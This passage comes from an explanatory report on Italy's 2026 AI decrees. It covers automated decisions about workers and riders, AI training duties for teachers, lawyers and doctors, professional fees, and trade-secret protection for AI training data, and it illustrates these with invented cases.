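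The most important addition in Decree 179 is nullity. Article 22 does not specify what happens to a dismissal that breaks it, and Article 11 of Law 132 does not make dismissals that breach its principles void. A lawyer could already have argued that an automated dismissal was void because it broke a mandatory rule. The Constitutional Court strengthened that argument in 2024 by extending reinstatement to void dismissals even where the law does not expressly call them void. Under the decree, lawyers no longer need to make that argument.

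The right to an explanation also goes further than the GDPR, whose specific right to information about a decision's logic mainly concerns automated decisions. The worker in the third version can ask about the system's role even though a manager made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act will give similar rights for high-risk systems, but only from December 2027.

The duty to inform workers in advance adds less protection than it seems to, because Article 41 refers back to the 1997 decree. Since 2023, that decree has covered only "fully automated" systems, and it exempts systems protected by trade secrets. The Piacenza company might claim that its system is not fully automated, because a manager makes the final decision. The worker could reply that the scoring is fully automated and that the 1997 decree covers systems that merely provide relevant indications. Article 11 of Law 132, which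 requires employers to inform workers about AI, refers to the same provision, so the same doubt applies to it.

Unlike the GDPR, the draft of Article 41 covers only employers that use AI systems as the AI Act defines them, and that definition excludes simple programs that only follow rules written by people. If the company used a program that automatically dismissed anyone who arrived late three times, Article 41 might not apply. The worker would then have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and the older argument about nullity.

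The draft sets no administrative fine for breaking Article 41, so enforcement depends on workers willing to sue. The Garante can still fine an employer that has also broken the GDPR.

### Job applicants

Suppose the same company advertises 20 warehouse jobs and gets 3,000 applications. Software rejects 2,700 of them before anyone in the personnel department reads them. The rejected applicants cannot rely on Article 41, because in August the government added an exclusion for candidate search and selection.

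*Curriculum scartati dall'Intelligenza artificiale* (Cavalli, 2026) traces the wording to the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, which advises companies that use AI in personnel management. On 24 July the firm wrote to the parliamentary committees proposing an amendment, with the stated aim of preserving companies' organisational efficiency. Eleven days later, the government's press release used almost the same wording, omitting only the words "screening" and "classification". The close match makes a coincidence unlikely, but it does not prove that the government copied the firm, since the proposal may have reached it through the committees or other businesses.

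There is a reasonable case for treating applicants differently from employees. An employer can't read 3,000 applications with the care it owes an employee it wants to dismiss. Nullity also works badly for rejected applicants. A court can restore a job that someone had, but it can't easily tell what would have happened if a person had read a rejected application. Some filters are also harmless, such as one that removes applicants without a forklift licence when the job legally requires one.

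One argument against the exclusion is that when the software rejects someone, no later decision follows, so the rejection is final in practice. SCHUFA supports this argument because the Court looked at what determined the outcome rather than at which step came last.

Automatic filters also make many mistakes. Cavalli cites a 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany:

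- 88% accepted that their software rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs.
- For mid-level jobs, the figure was 94%.
- 48% of those who used such filters for mid-level jobs automatically rejected people with a gap of more than six months in their work history.

That survey is five years old and mostly concerned software that matched keywords. Current language models are better at recognising the same skill in different words. But they do not help an applicant who spent a year caring for a parent if the employer has told the system to reject people with employment gaps. Cavalli also cites a more recent American survey of 1,000 hiring managers, in which 47% accepted that AI may have rejected people they would have wanted to interview. Cavalli points out that a company selling CVs designed to pass such filters commissioned this survey, so it deserves less weight.

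An Italian decree cannot override the GDPR, whose preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the decisions that Article 22 restricts. Cavalli therefore goes too far in concluding that software will decide who gets an interview until December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. European data protection authorities do accept in their guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need an automatic first selection. Even then, a rejected applicant can ask for a person to look at the case, though few will, because most never learn why they heard nothing.

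Discrimination law may be more useful to them. Ranieri, a professor of labour law at Catanzaro, argues in *Sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) that it offers particular advantages against algorithmic discrimination in access to work. One is that if an applicant can show, for example with statistics, that the software rejects women far more often than men, the employer may have to prove that it did not discriminate. A filter that rejects applicants with career gaps would be an obvious one to challenge, because women more often interrupt work to care for children. But the company holds the statistics that the applicant needs.

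The exclusion could also weaken the ban on automated hiring. The company could let software eliminate every candidate but one at each stage, then ask a manager to approve the person who is left. The manager would formally make the final decision but have no other candidate to choose. A court could treat this as a purely automated hiring decision, but the wording of the exclusion gives the company a good defence.

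### Delivery riders and the Foodinho case

In October 2022, a 26-year-old rider for the delivery platform Glovo died after a road accident in Florence. The next day, Glovo sent him an automatic message that it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms.

The Garante fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million in 2021 over a system that scored riders and influenced their access to shifts. In November 2024, after another investigation covering the data of more than 35,000 riders, it fined the company €5 million. Among other things, it found that Foodinho made automated decisions without giving riders adequate ways to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Garante could order changes and impose a fine, but it could not award lost earnings to a rider whose account the platform had wrongly closed.

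A deactivation without any human decision would fail the test in Article 41, like the first version of the Piacenza dismissal. But the article protects employees, and Glovo treated its riders as self-employed. Since 2015, Italian law has extended employees' protections to many self-employed people whose client organises their work, and in 2020 the Court of Cassation applied this to riders for another platform, Foodora. A Glovo rider could therefore try to use Article 41, but would first have to show that their contract qualifies for these protections.

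Decree 208/2026, a separate law that transposes the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, now makes this much easier. It has been in force since 2 December 2026, as Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) reports. Platform workers now count as employees unless proved otherwise, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria*.

Riders who really are self-employed are also protected. In NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l’algoritmo*, the labour lawyer Giampiero Falasca calls Article 9(7) the decree's most incisive constraint, because only a person may limit or close an account. The details of Decree 208 in this table come from the July draft, as quoted in Radiocor's *Lavoro*.

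| | Decree 179, Article 41 | Decree 208 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Anyone who works through a digital platform |
| Decisions | Hiring, changes to the job, dismissal, sanctions, performance reviews | Limiting, suspending or ending the contract, closing the account, and equally harmful measures |
| Role of the person | Takes the final decision | Takes the whole decision |
| Explanation | On request, with no deadline in the June draft | In writing, within 15 days of the request |
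| Consequence of a breach | The decision is void | The decision is void |

If Glovo automatically deactivated a rider's account today, the deactivation would be void whether the rider was employed or self-employed. An employed rider could claim reinstatement and back pay. A self-employed rider could argue that the contract had never ended, demand access to the account and claim damages for lost orders.

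The platform rule would delay the blocking of accounts that some people rent out illegally, often to migrants without a work permit. A platform may want to block such an account as soon as its software detects a different face, but the draft covers suspensions as well as closures, so a person would have to decide first. The rule also repeats the problem of the manager who never reads the files on a larger scale, since an employee who confirms 500 deactivations a day can't examine any of them properly.

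The government prepared the two texts at the same time. The Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026) reached Parliament on 31 July, four days before ministers gave Decree 179 its final approval. The government could have used the same wording and 15-day deadline in both, but it apparently did not, so a warehouse worker may wait longer for an explanation than a rider who delivers from the same warehouse.

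### Assessing risks and training staff

Article 42 of Decree 179 covers workplace safety. According to Coinlabs, employers have had two new duties since 23 October 2026, and the June draft contains both in very similar wording.

An employer must include AI in the risk assessment that Italian safety law already requires of every company with employees. The requirement covers AI systems that affect how work is organised, how fast people work, how they carry out their tasks, or decisions that matter for safety. The Piacenza company's scoring system clearly qualifies, because workers who fear a low score may lift boxes faster and hurt their backs. A chatbot that helps the accounts department write emails probably does not.

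The employer must also inform and train workers about the specific risks of the systems it uses and the measures it has taken against those risks. The warehouse workers might learn, for instance, that the system does not count a pause after a heavy load as lost time. A course on how language models work would not meet this requirement, which is separate from the general duty to teach staff about AI.

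Neither Coinlabs nor the draft mentions a transition period, so companies that already use such systems should have updated their assessments by now. The draft sets no new penalty, but the new assessment is part of the existing risk assessment, and Italian safety law already punishes employers if that is missing or inadequate, in serious cases under criminal law. Labour inspectors could therefore probably enforce Article 42 without waiting for further rules.

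Decree 208 adds similar duties for platforms. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali* reports that the decree extends safety obligations to automated monitoring, pressure from algorithms and harassment. A delivery platform would have to consider whether its time targets lead riders to run red lights.

The safety rules can also help a worker challenge a dismissal. If the Piacenza company's own assessment finds that picking more than 100 items an hour is unsafe, but the system gives a failing score to anyone below 110, the company will struggle to justify dismissing a worker who picked 100.

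## Teachers, lawyers and doctors: the duty to learn about AI

Besides the safety training that employers must give their staff, Decree 179 has a long series of articles on learning about AI. Some create duties with a deadline, while others only allow schools or public bodies to do things they could already do. The details below come from the June draft and the government's report on it, except where sources on the published decree confirm them.

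| Person | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The education ministry must set rules for AI training and update the curriculum | Whether a school offers AI lessons before then |
| Lawyer | Professional training must include a minimum number of hours on AI | The number of hours, and whether fees rise |
| Doctor | A share of compulsory continuing education must deal with AI | The size of the share |

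### A teacher in Palermo

Suppose a teacher of Italian at a *liceo* (an academic upper secondary school) in Palermo wants to know whether she now has to teach her pupils about AI, and whether she has to take a course first.

For now, whether students learn about AI depends on their school, since no rule requires schools to teach it. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, schools may cover AI in civic education, which already includes digital citizenship. They may also add modules in science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics.

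The national curriculum will matter more, because schools have to follow it. The current version for the *licei* dates from 2010, long before chatbots. The government wants the next version to include AI in all subjects, both as a topic and as a teaching tool. The Palermo teacher might then have her class compare a chatbot's summary of a Pirandello play with the play itself. The report gives no deadline for the update.

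The change may also reach other schools, including technical and vocational institutes. *Scuola e Intelligenza Artificiale*, Tecnica della Scuola's article on the August cabinet meeting, describes generative AI as entering upper secondary education in general.

Norway's government, by contrast, plans to ban generative AI in schools for pupils aged 6 to 13 and to allow it from 14 to 16 only under a teacher's supervision, according to a column edited by Orlando and Zampone (2026) in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*. The Italian report sets no such age limits.

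The education minister must issue a decree on AI training for new and serving teachers. The training should cover using generative AI in their daily work, privacy, how to assess online information critically, and ways of testing pupils' digital skills. Until that decree exists, the ministry's August 2025 guidelines still apply.

The report does not set a number of hours that each teacher must complete, so whether the training is compulsory remains disputed. Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza artificiale, formazione docenti obbligatoria* reports that in July Castellana of the teachers' union Gilda objected that innovation cannot rely on "disguised volunteering". A 2015 law already makes in-service training compulsory, but the collective agreement limits how much unpaid time a school can demand for it. The ministry's decree will have to stay within those limits or provide pay for the extra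 hours.

Regional school offices may set up local committees to advise schools on AI, data protection and pupils' rights, but members are not paid fees or expenses, so the provision will probably not reassure the union.

### The plan of up to €100 million

The most widely reported figure in the decree is €100 million for training teachers. The news agency Italpress puts it in the headline of *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026), and Tecnica della Scuola quotes education minister Giuseppe Valditara calling the funding a promise kept.

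According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, the money comes from the existing national programme for schools and skills for 2021–2027, which the EU helps to fund. The ministry can spend up to €100 million, and whatever it spends will no longer be available for the programme's other projects.

The reasoning behind the plan mostly concerns social media, contrary to what the headlines suggest. Its article is titled "educational emergency relating to the use of social media and artificial intelligence", and the government mentions shorter attention spans, unsuitable content, addictive behaviour and harm to children's emotional well-being. The plan also covers AI because pupils increasingly talk to systems that imitate a relationship, such as a chatbot that plays a friend.

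The Palermo teacher could therefore attend a course under this plan and learn mainly how to talk to 14-year-olds and their parents about time spent on TikTok. The course may well be useful, but it would not teach her how a language model works or when it produces a false quotation. A separate article covers general AI training for teachers, and the report does not assign the €100 million to that training.

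The sum is also modest for roughly 900,000 state school teachers. Divided among all of them, it comes to about €110 each, enough for a short online course. The ministry could instead train a few teachers in each school thoroughly and have them advise their colleagues. The programme's rules also restrict which regions and expenses qualify, so a teacher in Turin may not have the same access as one in Palermo.

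### A lawyer in Verona

The rules for professionals are stricter. Lawyers, architects, engineers and accountants belong to professional bodies that register them, discipline them and require them to keep up their training. The decree requires these bodies to include AI in both initial and continuing training.

The Governo italiano draft divides the content into three areas:

- how the systems used in the profession work, what their limits are, and how to write instructions for them
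- the AI Act and the Italian rules that implement it
- professional ethics, including the lawyer's responsibility for the result and what she must tell her client

The Verona lawyer would need more than a general lecture on the future of AI. She should learn, for example, that a language model can cite a nonexistent judgment, and that she is responsible if she includes it in a court document.

The draft requires a minimum number of hours of AI training in each period over which a profession checks its members' training. Each profession's national council sets the minimum, so it may differ between lawyers and architects.

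The councils have six months, until 23 April 2027, to change their training rules. *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (professione Architetto, 2026), an article on the published decree, confirms both the deadline and the obligation to take AI courses. Some councils also need an opinion or approval from their supervising ministry, which for lawyers is the Ministry of Justice. A council that writes its rules in March could easily miss the deadline while waiting for a reply.

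The government's report mentions no new penalty for a professional who skips the AI hours. Presumably the usual consequences of missing compulsory training apply, and these can include disciplinary action.

The draft extends the duty to the training that federations of associations promote for occupations without a professional register, if AI is relevant to the work. This could cover professional translators. But translators do not have to join an association to work, so unlike lawyers, they can avoid the training.

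### Fees that depend on the risk class

The decree also lets the use of AI affect what professionals earn. This rule was Article 46 in the report sent to Parliament and became Article 49 in the published decree, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati*.

Article 49 builds on a 2023 law on fair pay for professionals. That law protects them mainly against powerful clients, such as banks, insurers, public bodies and companies with more than 50 employees, which must pay fees in line with official tables. Under the article, the use of AI "may" lead to a "modulation" of the fair fee, linked to the system's risk class under the AI Act. Ministers have twelve months, until 23 October 2027, to add this to the tables.

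NT+ Diritto points out that the article sets no percentages and grants no automatic increase. The idea of an increase appears only in the government's report, and "modulation" could equally mean a reduction.

The government argues that a riskier system justifies a higher fee because it requires more skill, checking and responsibility. This makes sense in some cases. Suppose a labour consultant, who belongs to a regulated profession in Italy, uses a high-risk AI system to rank job applicants for a client. The consultant has to check whether it treats women or older applicants unfairly, and may have to explain the results. A careful check could take more time than the system saves.

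The Verona lawyer's work is different. A manufacturer with 80 employees asks her to find every clause on late delivery in 200 supply contracts. All the figures here are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the clauses | 40 hours | 1 hour |
| Checking the results | – | 12 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 13 hours |
| Fee | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Fee with a 10% supplement | – | €6,600 |

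Checking takes work, but the job still takes a third of the time, and a supplement would make the client pay more for it. The official tables for lawyers base fees mainly on the value of a case and the stages of the work, so the time saved does not automatically reduce the fee.

In this example, the risk class would probably not justify a supplement anyway. The AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret the law as high-risk, but not the same kind of tool in a lawyer's office. Its classes are based on the danger to people's health, safety and rights, which has little to do with how long a professional needs to check the output. The lawyer could spend a whole day looking for invented judgments in a draft from a system that is not high-risk.

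Linking fees to risk could also encourage professionals to choose the riskier of two programs that do the same job, because it would bring a higher fee. Ministers could limit this by allowing a supplement only when the job requires a high-risk system and the professional can document the checks.

The lawyers' representative body OCF (Organismo congressuale forense) is more worried about falling fees. In a statement quoted by NT+ Diritto, it asks the ministry to consider licences, cybersecurity, training and the work of setting up and verifying AI output, as well as the system's risk. Paolo Rossi and Vincenzo Caprioli, who speak for its AI commission, argue that AI must not become an "alibi" for paying lawyers less, and call it a paradox to demand more skill, investment and responsibility for less pay.

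OCF is right that the risk class alone doesn't reflect most of these costs, but its case for additional pay is weaker, because lawyers also pay for legal databases and office computers and recover the cost through their ordinary fees. The Verona lawyer saves 27 hours, which she can spend on other clients. A large client will notice the time saved too, because Law 132 requires professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use. A fair fee table would have to let the lawyer keep some of the gain from working faster without charging the client extra.

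The new tables are due almost six weeks before the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems begin, so the classification they depend on will have little practical effect at first. The fee rule also refers to the 2012 law on the legal profession, which Studio Cataldi's *Riforma dell'ordinamento forense 2026* describes as retired. NT+ Diritto's *Riforma forense in "Gazzetta"* reports that its replacement, Legislative Decree 216/2026, rewrote the profession's rules in 95 articles and took effect on 26 November. The reference should now point to the corresponding rule in the new decree, but the ministry will have to update the lawyers' tables while it carries out a much larger reform.

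### A family doctor in Ancona

Agenas, the national agency that supports Italy's regions on health care, is building an AI system for local health centres (*case di comunità*). According to the explanatory report in the Italian Senate's file, the system will make non-binding suggestions on diagnosis, treatment and prevention, especially for patients with chronic illnesses. Family doctors who work in these centres will have to know when to ignore its suggestions.

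Doctors, dentists, nurses and other health professionals already have to earn credits in Italy's national continuing medical education programme (*educazione continua in medicina*, ECM). The decree reserves a percentage of each person's three-year credit requirement for AI courses, which must cover technical, ethical and legal questions.

The National Commission for Continuing Training, which runs ECM, sets the percentage. Doctors usually need 150 credits every three years, at roughly one credit per hour, so a 5% share would mean 7.5 credits and a 10% share 15. The current period began in 2026, so the Commission will also have to decide whether the share applies to doctors who have already planned or completed their courses.

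The state and the regions must also agree within six months, again by 23 April 2027, to include AI in ECM programmes. The government's report gives no separate deadline for the National Commission to set the percentage. AI courses could therefore be part of ECM by the spring before health professionals know how many AI credits they have to take.

The new share may also be easy to avoid. Under a 2021 law, a health professional's malpractice insurance depends on completing at least 70% of the required credits. If the Commission set the AI share at 10%, the Ancona doctor could skip every AI course and still keep her cover. If her professional body checks her credits, it could discipline her for the missing ones.

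ECM may be the only organised training on AI for dentists in private practice, since they have no hospital to provide it. Quotidiano Sanità's *IA in odontoiatria. Dal 23 ottobre nuove regole per gli studi* (2026) reports that their associations, Andi and Aio, responded to the decree by putting "training and professional responsibility at the centre".

Anyone who wants to run a public health authority must first complete a management course organised by the regions, and Agenas has six months to choose AI programmes for these courses. This could have a large effect for little effort, because managers decide which systems a hospital buys and whether its doctors get time to learn how to use them.

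### Universities, courts, public offices and adult education

Universities must include AI in their degree programmes, but they can choose whether to create a new course or add a few lectures to an existing one. The Italian government's draft asks them to teach what each subject usually leaves out, so engineering and medical students learn about the ethics and law of AI, while law and literature students learn how the systems work. Every programme must also cover basics such as typical errors, human oversight and cybersecurity, to an extent that suits its subject. The ministry checks the results every year and may tie part of a university's funding to them, which gives this duty more force than most of the others.

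The Scuola superiore della magistratura, the national school for judges and prosecutors, trains judges in AI, and the Ministry of Justice trains clerks and other court staff. The courses must differ according to people's work and the risk of the systems they use. A judge who uses a high-risk tool to compare precedents has to learn how to oversee it, while a clerk who uses software to sort documents needs less training.

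For other public employees, the decree tasks the minister for public administration with coordinating recruitment and training, with help from the national school of administration. The draft sets no hours or deadline, so it gives a town hall official no specific right or duty.

Adults outside work or university can turn to the provincial centres for adult education, which already teach Italian to immigrants and help people finish school. The centres must offer practical, voluntary courses on AI and recognise what people have already learned elsewhere. Like most of these provisions, this one comes with no additional money, so a new AI course may take a teacher away from a language class.

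### Whether Italy now goes further than EU law

The government based several of these duties on Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, which is the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The article has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf.

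In the report it sent to Parliament on 3 July, the government said its rules for the professions and the courts were not "gold-plating", meaning national rules that go beyond what EU law requires. Three weeks later, the EU published the Digital Omnibus, which softened Article 4. The Commission had proposed that the EU and its member states encourage training, and that companies no longer have a duty. The final version appears to keep a duty for companies, but only to support their staff's AI literacy, not to ensure a particular level.

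Even before this change, the Italian rules for professionals went further than Article 4 of the EU AI Act. Article 4 never required professional bodies to offer courses, set no minimum hours, and covered only people who deal with AI systems. A lawyer who never uses AI was outside its scope, but the Italian rule requires her to take the course too.

The government's case is stronger for the courts, because the Ministry of Justice is a deployer and Article 4 applies to it directly. After the Omnibus, however, the detailed list of what court staff must learn is largely Italy's own choice, though the AI Act still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

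Going further is legal, because EU law leaves countries free to decide what schools teach and, within limits, what training a profession requires. Teaching lawyers about AI is useful even if they don't use it, because an opponent may use it or a client may bring them a contract that a chatbot wrote.

The duty also has a second legal basis, which the Omnibus did not affect. In Law 132, Parliament expressly told the government to provide for AI training by the professional bodies. The Verona lawyer therefore cannot refuse the training hours by arguing that Article 4 is now weaker.

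## A developer whose training methods are copied: trade secrets

A short chapter near the end of Decree 179 protects companies that keep their AI knowledge secret. Suppose a company in Trento sells software that recognises vine diseases from photographs of leaves. In February 2027, one of its engineers leaves for a competitor in Parma. She takes a copy of 400,000 photographs, which agronomists spent three years labelling, and of the training configuration, the file of settings used to train the company's model.

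Studio Cataldi confirms that the published decree extends trade secret protection to the components of AI training. The details below come from the June draft. The rule was Article 49 in the version sent to Parliament. Like the article on professional fees, it has probably moved three places later, to Article 52.

### When information counts as a trade secret

Article 98 of Italy's industrial property code, the *Codice della proprietà industriale* (Presidente della Repubblica, 2005), protects business information and technical know-how that a company lawfully controls. The information must meet three conditions:

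| Condition | The Trento company meets it if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: people in the field do not generally know the information and cannot easily get it | The labelled collection exists only on its own servers | An engineer published the configuration with a conference paper |
| Economic value that comes from the secrecy | A competitor would need years to build a similar collection | Any developer could find equally good settings in an afternoon |
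| Reasonable measures to keep it secret | Six engineers have access, under confidentiality agreements | All 40 employees and the interns can download it from a shared folder |

A trade secret can be a combination of things that are not secret individually. Even if every photograph came from a public website, the selection and the agronomists' labels could qualify. The configuration probably consists mostly of standard values, so the company could protect only the combination it found through its own tests.

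Laura Fabiani explains in the legal column edited by Orlando and Zampone that economic value here means the competitive advantage a company gets from secrecy. If the company paid its agronomists €600,000, that alone does not make the labels a trade secret, but it helps show how much the competitor saved by copying them.

A small company where everyone trusts each other can easily neglect protective measures. These only have to be reasonable, so the Trento company does not need the security of a bank. But if it left the files in an open folder, it would have no trade secret to defend, regardless of the decree's provisions on training data.

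### What the decree adds

The Governo italiano draft adds paragraph 1-bis to Article 98. Under this paragraph, protected business information also includes data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI systems, if they meet the three conditions. The draft defines algorithms and mathematical methods as model architectures, optimisation functions, training procedures and configurations, and any other technical element that serves to develop AI systems.

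Both things the engineer took are therefore on the list. But they could already have been trade secrets before October 2026, because Article 98 has always covered technical information in general. The government's report in the Senato della Repubblica file describes the new paragraph as a clarification that does not make protection automatic or stronger. Fabiani agrees that it introduces no new category of intangible property.

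The Trento company gains little in practice. Its lawyers no longer have to argue that the code can cover a training configuration, though few judges would have doubted it. They still have to prove the three conditions, which is usually the difficult part of such a case.

Secrecy matters to AI developers partly because other legal protections are limited. European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, and a patent owner must publish the invention. The separate EU database right may also protect the collection of photographs, but it would not cover the settings.

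### Why the list leaves out model weights

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. They are often a developer's most valuable asset. If the engineer had copied the Trento model's weights, the competitor could have run the model the same day, without needing photographs or doing any training.

The new paragraph does not mention weights. The government's report gives two reasons: Parliament had asked for rules on training, and weights are the result of training; and the government wanted to avoid an overlap with the rules on models and how developers release them. The report adds that weights can still be trade secrets under the general definition in Article 98 if they meet the same conditions. Fabiani likewise writes that trade secret law can protect machine-learning models.

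A defendant could argue that lawmakers meant to exclude weights, because they listed so many other components and left out the best-known one. The word "also" in the new paragraph weakens this argument, since it adds examples to a general definition without limiting the definition to them. So does the government's report, although a court does not have to follow it. In some cases weights may fall under the new paragraph itself, because developers often start from an older model's weights and train it further, and those weights then serve to develop the new system.

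How a developer distributes a model matters more. Once the Trento company publishes the weights for anyone to download, they are no longer secret, but the photographs and the configuration can remain so. If it keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers send in pictures, the weights can stay secret too. An app that contains the whole model is a harder case, because whether the weights are still secret may depend on how well the company has encrypted the model.

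### What the competitor may still do

Trade secret law does not give anyone a monopoly on an idea. According to the government's report, the decree does not affect independent discovery, lawful reverse engineering or freedom of research.

The Parma company could therefore hire its own agronomists, run its own tests and arrive at the same settings. It could also buy the Trento software and study how it reacts to different leaves. EU law allows a buyer to observe, test and take apart a product, unless a valid contract forbids it.

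The contract matters especially for AI. The Parma company could send a million unlabelled photographs to the Trento software and train its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation. If the terms of use prohibit this, the Parma company will struggle to argue that it was lawful reverse engineering. If they don't, the Trento company probably has a weak claim under trade secret law.

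The engineer can also use the skills and experience she gained at work. For example, if she learned that photographs taken after rain confuse this kind of model, she can use that knowledge in her next job. She cannot use the exact settings, even if she memorised them instead of copying the file, though the company would find it much harder to prove that she had used them from memory. To keep her from working for a competitor at all, the company would have needed a written and paid non-compete agreement, which in Italy can last at most three years, or five for senior managers.

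### Stopping the copy and claiming money

The government wrote no new remedies, but placing the new paragraph in Article 98 made the code's existing ones available. The Trento company can ask a court for urgent measures before the full trial, such as a temporary ban on using the files. The court can also send an expert to examine the competitor's computers. A careful company may have deliberately mislabelled a few dozen photographs in advance. If the Parma model repeats the same mistakes, copying is the most likely explanation.

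The competitor is liable if it knew, or should have known, that the engineer had taken the files unlawfully. If the engineer arrives with 400,000 labelled photographs, the competitor has good reason to ask where they came from.

In the final judgment, the court can prohibit further use, order the deletion of the files and award money. With invented figures, the claim might look like this:

| Basis | Amount |
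|---|---|
| Profit the Trento company lost | €200,000 |
| Profit the Parma company made from the copied files | €350,000 |
| Fee for a licence to use them | €150,000 |

The Trento company can claim €350,000 in total, made up of its own lost profit and the amount by which the competitor's profit exceeds that loss. If it cannot prove its lost profit, the licence fee generally serves as a minimum for that loss.

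Deleting the files does not remove what the Parma model has already learned from them. The code also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, so the Trento company could ask for a ban on selling the model until the competitor retrains it without the photographs. A model that customers only use online may not count as "goods", however. If the competitor acted in good faith and a ban would be disproportionate, the court can order compensation instead.

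Anyone who evades the court's orders risks up to three years in prison under Article 388 of the criminal code. An older offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, covers people who reveal or exploit trade secrets they learned through their work.

Article 50 of the version sent to Parliament assigns disputes about the new paragraph to the specialised business sections, which exist in certain courts, usually one per region, and already hear trade secret cases. The government describes the article as confirming the existing rule. The Trento company would ordinarily sue in Bologna, whose specialised section covers Parma. The judges there know intellectual property law, but will probably need a court-appointed expert to compare two training configurations.

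### Secrets and the AI Act's duties to disclose

The vine software is neither a general-purpose model nor high-risk, so the AI Act hardly requires the Trento company to disclose anything about its training. A company in Milan that trains a large language model has to disclose much more under Article 53:

| What it must disclose | Who receives it | Whether it can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the content used for training | The public | No, but details outside the summary can |
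| Technical documentation, including training methods | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build systems on the model | Yes, if they agree to keep it confidential |

The Commission's template for the public summary covers the main types and sources of data. For content collected from the web, the company must list the domains that supplied the most, generally the top 10%, with a shorter list for small companies. A competitor could learn from this which newspapers and forums the Milan company used, but not how it filtered the texts, in what proportions it mixed them or which settings it chose. Those are the details a rival would most like to copy. Under the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, to take account of trade secrets.

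A developer cannot refuse a lawful demand for documents because they contain trade secrets. When ACN examines the training data of a high-risk system, Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep the information confidential, so the information remains a trade secret after the inspection. The same duty applies to notified bodies and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. Authorities may ask only for what they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it.

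Italian law could not have changed this balance in companies' favour, because the AI Act takes precedence. Fabiani sees the new paragraph as a counterpart to the Act's transparency rules, which put more information about AI into circulation. But the paragraph offers little protection against that risk, because a leak from an authority would already breach Article 78.

### People who need evidence

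The more serious objection is that secrecy keeps evidence from people with a legitimate claim, and the answer to it depends largely on who is requesting the evidence.

A novelist in Naples suspects that the Milan company trained its model on her books even though she had reserved her rights. EU copyright law lets authors opt out of commercial text and data mining, and Law 132 applies this rule to AI. The public summary may mention books or a website that hosts them, but it need not list individual titles.

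She can ask a court to order the company to hand over the relevant records. Italian copyright law requires her to present serious evidence first, for instance that the model reproduces long passages from her novel. The court must protect confidential information when it makes the order, and it can draw conclusions if the company refuses without justification. This works for an author whose text the model has memorised, but helps much less if the company used her books and the model never quotes them.

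People harmed by an AI system, such as the patient with the undiagnosed tumour, are in a better position because of Decree 160. According to Orlando and Zampone's column, which describes a draft of the decree, a court can order the defendant or a third party to produce evidence on how a system works if the claimant shows the claim is plausible. This evidence can include logs, risk management records, parts of the technical documentation and information on human oversight. The Italian draft extends such orders to claims based on contractual and strict liability, whereas the withdrawn EU proposal of 2022 limited them to claims based on fault.

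The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets, and the judge takes measures to protect them. For example, a judge might let the patient's expert read the test results on lung images but not copy the complete training set. The rule covers damage caused "in the use" of an AI system, so it probably does not help the novelist, whose complaint is about training.

**Defendants.** In the same column, Nicolò Amore criticises the lack of a similar right in criminal cases. A patient can obtain a system's technical documentation to claim damages, but the draft gives no comparable right to the man in Florence whom the police identified with facial recognition. Amore reasonably considers this a paradox, since the defendant could lose his liberty.

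**Workers.** The warehouse worker in Piacenza needs to know which factors lowered her score, and her right to an explanation covers them. She rarely needs the training configuration. Her employer may still claim that the factors are secret. In a 2025 Austrian case, a mobile phone company had rejected a customer after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that a company cannot decide alone whether such information is secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

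**Whistleblowers.** Italy's 2023 whistleblowing law could have protected the Trento engineer if she had copied files to show that her employer was breaking the AI Act. The law can protect someone who reveals a secret through the proper channels and reasonably believes that this is necessary to expose the breach. It would not protect the engineer for giving the photographs to a competitor.

Freedom of research allows a university to study the Milan company's model from outside and publish its findings, within the terms of use, but does not entitle it to see the training data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to certain data from very large online platforms, with safeguards for trade secrets, but the AI Act has no equivalent provision for AI developers' data.

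Article 16 of Law 132 instructed the government to define the rights and obligations of those who use data, algorithms and mathematical methods to train AI, along with remedies and penalties. The chapter on trade secrets appears to be the response, although the preamble of the June draft singles out Article 24 as its basis. The chapter does less than Parliament asked, since it confirms the remedies of companies that hold training data but adds no rights for the people whose work or information the data contains. The time limit for using Article 16 has expired, so giving the novelist a right to know whether her books are in the training set would probably take a new law.
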